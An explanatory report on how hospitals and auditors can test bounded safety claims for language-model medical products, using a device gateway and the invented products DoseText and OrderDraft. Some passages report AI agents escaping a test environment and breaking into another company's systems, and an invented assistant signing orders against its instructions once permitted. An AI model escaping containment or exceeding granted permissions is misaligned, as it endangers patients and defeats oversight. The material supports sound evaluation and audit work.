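A structural argument shows that an event can't happen as long as certain assumptions hold, so people can check the assumptions instead of waiting for the event. If E is the harmful event and A means that all the assumptions hold, then

P(E) ≤ P(E | A) + P(not A).

If a fixed rule blocks E whenever A holds, the first term is zero, and the risk is at most the chance that an assumption fails. One assumption behind the rule that limits paracetamol is that the drug table lists every product containing it. A pharmacist can compare the table with the hospital's stock list in an afternoon, without processing any orders. The language model's error rate isn't part of the calculation, provided the model can't affect the rule or its data.

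This argument doesn't require two components to fail independently, as multiplying their failure rates would. Butler and Finelli show how misleading an assumption of independence can be. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the joint failure rate at one in 10 billion hours, a thousand times too low.

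Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, which are easier to analyse. They also cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety cases from assuming that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other protection as well. But in 2011 they called the idea of one numerical limit for every system "absurd", because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

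### A gateway that can't change device settings

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) shows how to state a bounded claim. It describes a research prototype of a software gateway between AI agents and bedside devices such as patient monitors and ventilators. Through the gateway, an agent can read measurements and alarms and propose a change, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen to 45%. The gateway checks the proposal against an allowed range and the device's current state, then reports whether it would be acceptable. It never sends the change to the ventilator, even if someone has approved it.

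For every request q from an agent and every device d, the claim is

W(q) = 0 and state of d after q = state of d before q,

where W(q) is the number of commands that q causes the gateway to send to devices. The second part applies only in controlled tests, because a real patient's heart rate can change while an agent is reading it.

Gerlach and Fischer assume that nobody has tampered with the code or its configuration, that the component connected to the devices can only observe them, and that nothing bypasses the gateway. They exclude hacked computers, forged devices and the question of whether a proposal is good for the patient.

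They tested the claim in three ways. First, they read 12 data resources and made seven tool calls, some of them invalid, while a counter recorded any attempt to send a device command. It recorded none. Second, they searched the 17 agent-facing source files and found no forbidden command. Third, they mapped the nine states a request or proposal can be in and the 14 steps between them, and found that none of the steps affects a device.

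The 19 requests wouldn't establish much by themselves, since 19 successes, even on randomly chosen requests, are compatible with a failure rate of about 15%. The code inspection is stronger evidence because the agent's side of the gateway has no command for changing a device. But Gerlach and Fischer acknowledge that their checks don't prove the property for every possible run of the program.

They also had five language models do 28 tasks three times each, such as identifying active alarms. The models passed 414 of the 420 attempts. In three of the failures, a model wrote that no alarm was active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true". Software that read only that field would have received the wrong alarm status. The gateway's limit doesn't prevent this kind of error, but it does mean that the error can't directly change a ventilator's settings. (An ordinary program without a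 language model got all 28 tasks right.)

The devices were simulated, and the gateway has never run on a hospital network. Gerlach and Fischer write that their work is not "evidence of general clinical safety" and that any deployment would need its own safety case. They did the testing themselves, but they published the code and test materials for a numbered version, so outsiders can repeat most of the checks. Their design allows for a future path for sending commands to devices, and the current claim would no longer apply if someone added it.

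### An assurance case for an invented product

An assurance case sets out this kind of reasoning for a whole product. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the claim, the argument, the evidence and defeaters among the parts of an assurance case. Defeaters are doubts or objections that could undermine any of the other parts.

Suppose a company sells DoseText, an invented product that sends patients messages about their medicines after they leave hospital. A language model writes each message but leaves a blank for the dose, which ordinary code fills in from the prescription record. A filter blocks any message with a digit in the model's part of the text, in case the model writes a dose itself.

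| Part | DoseText's assurance case |
|---|---|
| Claim | No message states a dose that differs from the prescription record |
| Argument | A dose gets into a message only if the code inserts it or the model writes it. The code copies doses exactly, and the filter blocks doses that the model writes |
| Evidence | A proof that the code copies doses exactly, a proof that the filter blocks every digit, and 30,000 test messages from version 4 of the model, none with a dose in words |
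| Assumptions | The model writes doses only in digits, the code opens the right patient's record, and no message bypasses the filter |
| Defeater, answered | Staff could switch off the filter. (The permissions list shows that no hospital account can do this.) |
| Defeater, unanswered | The model could write "two tablets" in words |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A log entry showing that DoseText sent a wrong dose would rebut the claim. Finding that all 30,000 test messages were about the same drug would undercut it.

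The unanswered defeater shows that the claim is too strong, because "no message" is absolute and part of the argument depends on a test that can only support a limit of about 1 in 10,000. The company should weaken the claim or change the design.

#### How a model update breaks the case

The company then replaces version 4 of the model with version 5, which writes in a friendlier style and spells out small numbers. "Take two tablets tonight" contains no digit, so it passes the filter. If 1 in 50 messages now gives a dose in words and 1 in 100 of those doses is wrong, 20 of every 100,000 messages state a wrong dose.

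Both proofs are still valid. The filter still blocks every digit and would pass a test because its code hasn't changed, and the results for version 4 are still correct. But the argument now fails because the model no longer writes doses only in digits. Mirto and colleagues point out that agents often fail because of how their components work together, so testing each component separately isn't enough.

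Repeating 300 of the test messages with version 5 would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The company could also design the product so that the claim doesn't depend on the model's writing style, for example by having the model choose from complete messages written by a pharmacist, with no free text around them. The messages would sound stiffer, but the next model update couldn't break the claim in the same way.

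In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings should list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding about DoseText would therefore apply only to version 4. Researchers have paid little attention to whether a system stays valid over time, which was the main subject of only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed.

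### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product to pass, so confirmation bias may lead them to look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook the rest. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among the problems identified by Leveson, whose *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examines safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. *NYTimes*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, adds that reviewers have the same bias. It argues that unless regulators can counter this, specific rules based on past experience will work better.

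A well-known example of this criticism concerns a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* reports that Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible, although they reject some other objections, such as the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. This matters for hospitals because, as Hobbs notes, regulators increasingly require safety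 cases for medical devices.

The main way to counter confirmation bias in an assurance case is to make the search for objections part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends looking systematically for these objections, called defeaters, and documenting the answers. It also suggests writing a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters against confirmation bias in real systems.

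This probably helps, but a company can choose objections it already knows how to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends a written reason for every defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. It would be safer for the objections to come from someone who gains nothing from the sale. Someone whose job was to get a wrong dose past DoseText's filter would probably try spelling out numbers as words early on.

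### What auditors can conclude

An auditor could play that role, but what an auditor can find out depends on access.

| The auditor gets | It can establish | It can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | That a failure occurs, or an upper limit on the error rate for the kind of cases it tried | That an event is impossible, or that the answers come from the version patients use |
| Documents | What the vendor intends, and whether its argument and assumptions make sense | That the vendor built the product as described |
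| Code, permissions and logs | Whether a forbidden action has a path, what the system did, and which version did it | How often text misleads people, or what happened outside the logs |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps with different audit tasks. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small models that answer yes or no, and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes reports a model's answer to a different question. They scored how well an auditing program detected the swaps, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

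With only yes-or-no answers, the auditing program scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Its average score rose by 0.08 when it could also see the number behind each answer, and by roughly another 0.11 when it could see the model's internal calculations, which was still far from perfect. A chatbot's reply contains much more information than a yes or no, so swaps may be easier to detect in practice. But the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume it can tell from a vendor's test website which version is answering.

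An auditor doesn't always need more access to a model. In estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries helped much more than access to its internal calculations. More queries would probably also help more in checking a claim like the one from Pieces, because an error rate is also an average over outputs.

Access to a model's internals can also give false confidence. Goyal and colleagues trained programs to detect lies by four large language models. With the most data and full access, the programs scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on new kinds. The researchers didn't test the value of documents or logs.

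#### From company statements to direct checks

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that combine these kinds of access. They focus on the largest AI developers, but the differences between the levels also apply to hospital vendors.

At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks querying the system and reading a limited set of documents. They mostly take the company's statements at face value, so they can't tell whether staff follow the written procedures. At the second level, they spend months examining logs, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. They also confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. This can reveal careless work or selective reporting of flattering results, but could still miss sophisticated fraud.

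The third level involves years of monitoring with full access, and the fourth aims to detect even determined deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. An audit of one limit in one medical product should cost much less, particularly if the vendor has put the limit in a small, separate component.

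Logs need protection too, because a vendor could edit them before the auditor arrives. In Gerlach and Fischer's gateway, each log entry is mathematically linked to the one before it, so a later change is detectable. But someone could still delete the most recent entries undetected unless an outsider keeps a record of where the log ended.

#### Who chooses the questions and pays the auditor

Good access is of limited use if the company controls the audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

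Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, a practice that also concerns critics of notified bodies. From the third level up, the audited company couldn't pay for the audit. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. But these rules would also make auditors give up some of the easiest ways to earn money from the companies they assess.

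## How a hospital can test a claim

Few hospitals will ever commission an audit on that scale, but a hospital can do much of the checking itself when it buys a product. Suppose a 300-bed hospital is considering OrderDraft, an invented assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders for a doctor to sign. The vendor sells it as "unable to prescribe". (The hospital and all its results are invented too.)

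The claim covers only orders that take effect without a doctor's decision. It leaves out wrong drafts, which are probably the greater danger because a busy doctor may sign them. The hospital therefore needs to check whether the claim is true and how much the design protects patients.

### From the first pitch to the documents

At the first meeting, the hospital asks the four questions and gets the answers in the middle column. It asks again in writing, and three weeks later the vendor's engineers send the answers in the right column.

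| Question | Rhetorical answer | Substantive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim rule out? | "The doctor is always in control" | No order becomes active unless a prescriber has signed it, with the drug, dose and directions that the prescriber saw |
| By what mechanism? | "Multiple layers of clinical guardrails" | OrderDraft's account in the record system can create drafts but can't sign or release them, whatever the language model writes |
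| On what assumptions? | "It works with every major record system" | The account has only the listed permissions, and no other software releases drafts automatically |
| Who checked it, and which version? | "More than 200 hospitals trust us" | A security company tested release 4.2 in March. Nobody outside the vendor has tested release 4.3, which uses a newer language model |

The engineers' answer about versions is the least flattering of the eight and probably the most useful, since the hospital now knows that the March report doesn't cover the product it would be buying. It then requests:

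- the regulatory record, meaning an FDA clearance or the vendor's written reasons for thinking that the product isn't a device
- an architecture diagram that marks which parts are language models and which can write to a patient's record
- the permission list for OrderDraft's account
- the exact versions of the language model and the vendor's own software
- a test report with denominators, meaning the number of cases behind each percentage
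- a list of known failures and what the vendor did about each one

The error rate depends on which patients are counted. The vendor advertises that 99.6% of drafts have the right dose. According to the report, three of 800 drafts had the wrong dose, and all three were among the 40 drafts for patients with poor kidney function, an error rate of 7.5% for that group.

The vendor sends an empty list of known failures. A language-model product in 200 hospitals has certainly failed somewhere, so the vendor either doesn't record failures or doesn't share them. The hospital can point out that Pieces agreed in Texas to tell its customers about known risks. The vendor also sends its ISO certificates, which cover how the company works and don't show what OrderDraft's account can do.

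### Trying to make OrderDraft prescribe

The vendor's permission list describes what the account should be able to do. To check this, an analyst at the hospital exports the real settings, then logs in to a test copy of the record system as OrderDraft. The analyst tries to sign an order, release one, change one that a doctor has already signed, and adjust a dose under a standing protocol.

The system refuses everything except the protocol adjustment. Someone at the hospital created OrderDraft's account by copying a pharmacist's, and pharmacists there can adjust some doses without a doctor's signature. The vendor described its design correctly, but the copied permissions let OrderDraft prescribe at this hospital.

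The analyst also finds that OrderDraft can change a draft while a doctor has it open. A doctor opens a draft for 5 mg, a new laboratory result arrives, and OrderDraft changes the dose to 10 mg just before the doctor signs, so the doctor signs an order for a dose they never saw. The vendor fixes this by locking any draft that someone has open.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) supports this kind of test. It recommends that AI "recommend, not execute" medication changes, and that hospitals give it only the access its task requires. It compares an AI agent with too many permissions in the record system to a compromised insider. It also warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults, so the hospital should run the permission check automatically every night.

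### Running it silently on local cases

For four weeks, OrderDraft reads live records and writes drafts that nobody treating the patients can see. Doctors order as usual, so the hospital can compare the drafts with the doctors' orders.

Of 2,000 drafts, 1,900 match the doctor's order. Two pharmacists compare the other 100 with the doctors' orders, without knowing which version came from the AI, and judge that six of the AI's drafts could have caused serious harm. That is 0.3% of all drafts, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. Five of the six are among the 150 drafts for patients with poor kidney function, a rate of about 3.3%, which again can't be seen from the vendor's average.

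A matching draft can still be wrong if the doctor and the AI made the same mistake, so the pharmacists also read 300 matching drafts chosen at random. They find no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the matching drafts could still contain one, which would mean up to 19 more drafts with serious errors.

The pharmacists should also count the doctors' serious errors. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020), written for the English health service, advises buyers to compare a product's performance with whatever it will replace or assist. If the doctors' orders contained ten serious errors, six from the AI system would look quite good, though the numbers are too small to establish a difference.

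### Planting errors

To estimate how many wrong drafts doctors would sign, which the silent run can't show, the hospital asks 20 doctors to work through 30 drafts each, for invented patients and at their normal speed. Each doctor's set contains one wrong dose and one omission, such as a blood thinner the patient takes at home.

The doctors catch 16 of the 20 wrong doses but only 10 of the 20 omissions. Overall they catch 65%, though with just 40 planted errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 78%.

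Suppose OrderDraft will write 60,000 drafts a year, and 0.3% of them, or 180, contain a serious error. If doctors catch 65% of these, they will sign the other 63. Those orders would be consistent with the claim that OrderDraft cannot prescribe, because a doctor signed each one. Pharmacists and nurses may stop some of them, but real errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones, in which case doctors would sign more than 63.

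The result depends on which clinicians take part. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, the chief medical information officer of WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, describes starting with small pilots among "engaged clinicians". This limits the harm from a bad product, but enthusiasts probably check drafts more carefully than a tired colleague at the end of a night shift, so the hospital should test the system with both. The Health Sector Coordinating Council also recommends checking that the workflow enforces human verification of critical decisions. Software can require a signature, but the hospital can only find out whether the doctor verified anything before signing by running an exercise like this one.

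### Switching off the safeguards

OrderDraft has two safeguards of its own. A fixed rule blocks doses outside a permitted range, and a second language model reviews every draft. The hospital's record system adds an allergy check that rejects unsafe drafts. In the test environment, the hospital runs the same 500 difficult cases several times, with different safeguards switched off each time.

| Switched off | Seriously wrong drafts that reach the doctor |
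|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Dose rule | 31 |
| Second model | 13 |
| Dose rule and second model | 48 |
| Allergy check | 20 |

Switching off only the second model lets through one more error, but when the dose rule is off, the second model reduces the number of errors from 48 to 31. It mostly catches errors that the rule would have caught anyway, so it is a decent backup for the rule but not the extra layer of protection described in the vendor's brochure. The allergy check stops eight errors, but it belongs to the hospital, so a hospital without one would get worse results from the same product.

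The test also shows that OrderDraft keeps sending drafts, without warning anyone, when the dose rule is off. This is a design fault because doctors would have no way of knowing if the rule crashed in normal use. The hospital asks the vendor to make OrderDraft stop sending drafts whenever the rule isn't running.

To see how much the permission limit contributes, the hospital briefly gives the test account the right to sign orders. OrderDraft signs four orders, so the model's instructions not to sign are unreliable and the claim depends entirely on the account settings.

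Some vendors won't let a customer switch parts of the product off. They could still run the test themselves on the hospital's cases while someone from the hospital watches.

### Putting the claim in the contract

The hospital now knows which property it wants the vendor to promise, so it asks for these terms before signing.

| Term | What the hospital asks for |
|---|---|
| Warranty | With a correctly configured account, no draft becomes an active order unless a prescriber has signed it as displayed. If one does, the vendor refunds a year's fees and pays for any resulting harm |
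| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the language model, its instructions or the safeguards, and a test copy of the new version |
| Audit and logs | Access at any time to a log of each draft, its software version, the doctor's changes and the time before signing, plus the right to bring in an outside auditor |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours if the warranted property fails at any customer |
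| Suspension | The right to switch the product off immediately, for everyone or for one group of patients, without paying fees in the meantime |

The words "correctly configured" are a concession to the vendor, which can reasonably refuse to pay for a mistake like the copied pharmacist account. In return, the vendor has to specify the correct configuration. Incidents at other customers matter because a rare failure may happen only once a year across 200 hospitals, probably at one of the others.

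The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample clauses that hospitals can adapt. The one on updates is stronger than the hospital's request, since it lets the customer delay or reject an update and return to the previous version. But if the vendor rents its language model from a supplier that retires old versions, the right to reject an update may last only a few months. The hospital should ask how long the vendor can keep the current model running.

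Other sample clauses are weaker for this purpose. The performance clause guarantees a minimum accuracy, not that a particular event can't happen. The termination clause requires 30 days' notice of an uncured breach, which is too slow if a product has started to activate orders by itself. The liability clause caps what the vendor owes, with exceptions for privacy violations, gross negligence and a few others, but not for ordinary errors that injure patients. A separate clause makes the vendor cover claims over AI-generated output, but "subject to Customer's proper use". A vendor could argue that a doctor who signed a wrong draft wasn't using the product properly, so the hospital should define proper use in advance.

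### The second year

Fourteen months after the purchase, the vendor notifies the hospital of release 5.0, which has a new language model and a button for signing ten drafts at once. The hospital installs it in the test environment first. The installer restores the account's default settings, and the automated check shows that OrderDraft can again adjust doses under protocol. The analyst corrects the settings before any patient is affected.

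The hospital also repeats the planted-error exercise with the new button. Doctors now catch 18 of the 40 errors, or 45%. If the new model makes serious errors as often as the old one, doctors will sign about 99 of them a year instead of 63. The vendor's claim remains true because a doctor still signs every order. The hospital repeats the silent run, then accepts the new model but rejects the button.

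According to the hospital's logs, doctors changed 5% of drafts in the first year but only 2% in the second. Either the drafts have improved or the doctors have stopped checking them, and the hospital can't tell which from the logs alone. If the doctors catch few planted errors, that would suggest they have stopped checking.

Such records are still worth keeping. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal AI rules, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. Outsiders learned this because the government had kept records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

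### How far existing guides reach

Hospitals can start from existing guides, though most were built for other kinds of claim. The Health AI Partnership's disclosure framework has five domains, which Healthcare Innovation lists as capabilities and intended use, performance and compliance, data stewardship, integration requirements, and lifecycle management. Mark Sendak, who helped develop it, argues that a model card, a short standard summary of an AI tool, suits front-line clinicians but has too little detail for buyers. OrderDraft's buyer should be able to use the framework to get the intended use, the test results and the vendor's maintenance plans. None of the domains is specifically about the mechanism or its assumptions, so the buyer should add questions about both.

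The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide comes closest to testing an architecture claim, because it treats permissions as a security matter and has hospitals test them. It also rates tools that support clinicians who "retain full control and review all outputs" as medium risk, and automated dosing recommendations as high risk. OrderDraft fits both descriptions. Its vendor would naturally prefer the medium rating, but the hospital found that doctors missed 35% of the planted errors, which is a good reason to rate it high risk.

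The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a partnership of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers the hospital's own practices, including governance, privacy, monitoring, staff training and voluntary reporting of safety events. It could persuade a hospital's board to pay for the tests above, but it doesn't include a method for finding out whether OrderDraft can sign an order.

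Joshi and Cushnan's 2020 buyer's guide for England is mostly of historical interest. One of its ten questions is whether the product performs in line with the manufacturer's claims, and they call the CE mark a "minimum threshold". But their advice on performance covers models that classify or predict, and measures such as sensitivity and specificity can't show what a software account has permission to do.

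#### The end of a federal disclosure rule

US hospitals are about to lose one source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, certified record systems that offer these tools have had to show users 31 facts about each one, including who paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, and how the developer validated it. Nonalgorithmic reports that a new rule, HTI-5, ends this requirement on 28 December 2026, along with a requirement to manage the tools' risks. ONC, which wrote both the existing requirements and HTI-5, had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule removes 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still drops the AI disclosures.

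ONC argued for removing the disclosures on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be left to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record systems, said several of the rule's changes would benefit both developers and providers. Most of the public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside, which seems a good reply to ONC's first argument. The FDA also can't oversee the safety of decision-support tools that fall outside device law.

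The 31 facts were about how a tool was built, tested and maintained, so they would have helped a hospital check OrderDraft's accuracy more than its permissions. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals require these facts in their contracts and again with every model update.

### Can a small hospital do this?

The obvious objection is that all this is too much work. The invented hospital spent about 160 hours before it signed:

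| Check | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Permissions | 16 hours |
| Silent run, with two pharmacists each spending five minutes on 400 drafts | 67 hours |
| Planted errors, with an hour for each doctor and 20 hours of preparation | 40 hours |
| Switching off safeguards | 40 hours |

A 300-bed hospital can probably spare a month of one person's time to test a product that will draft 60,000 orders a year. A rural hospital with 20 beds and one pharmacist may not be able to, and it also has too few cases. At the same rate of orders, its four-week silent run would produce about 133 drafts, and finding no serious errors in them would leave an upper bound of 2.3% on the rate of serious errors.

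Many US hospitals do much less than this. Depending on the survey, only 61% to 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated even its accuracy. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the health sector has asked the federal health department for help with evaluating AI tools.

Shared testing is the most promising answer. Results from tests with safeguards switched off should carry over to any hospital with the same version of the AI system and a similar record system, and 15 small hospitals that pooled their silent runs would have as many drafts as the large one. But most of what hospitals share today is information from vendors. According to Healthcare Dive, CHAI runs a free registry of model cards where developers enter their own tools. CHCANYS, a New York association of community health centres, has a common list of questions for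 vendors, *AI Vendor Vetting*. CHAI also drafted a certification scheme that would require independent testing laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers (Healthcare IT News, *CHAI*).

Contracts can prevent hospitals from sharing test results. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample confidentiality clause covers security assessments and performance benchmarks, so a hospital that signed it unchanged might not be free to warn other hospitals about a failed test. Joshi and Cushnan recommend keeping contracts as open as possible. A hospital should at least insist on the right to share its own test results with the vendor's other customers.

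A vendor that wouldn't discuss a warranty with one 20-bed hospital might accept it for a purchasing group of a hundred. However, US purchasing groups commonly collect fees from the vendors whose products they list, so they have a conflict of interest like that of notified bodies. Hospitals should ask a group whether it tested the product or only negotiated the price.

Relying on regulators is harder to defend at the moment. The FDA may never have reviewed OrderDraft if its maker relies on the decision-support exclusion. The law firm Baker Donelson also reports an argument that no central agency could effectively monitor AI on its own after it goes on sale, because performance depends on local conditions. The copied pharmacist account is an example, since a regulator could have approved OrderDraft's design without learning how this hospital had set it up.

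The one check that a small hospital can't leave to others also takes the least staff time. An analyst took two days to run forbidden requests and find that OrderDraft could prescribe. A hospital without an analyst could ask its record-system supplier to run the same requests while someone from the hospital watches. A hospital that can't measure how often the drafts are wrong can limit OrderDraft to drugs for which a wrong dose rarely does serious harm, and exclude patients with poor kidney function until a larger hospital publishes its results.
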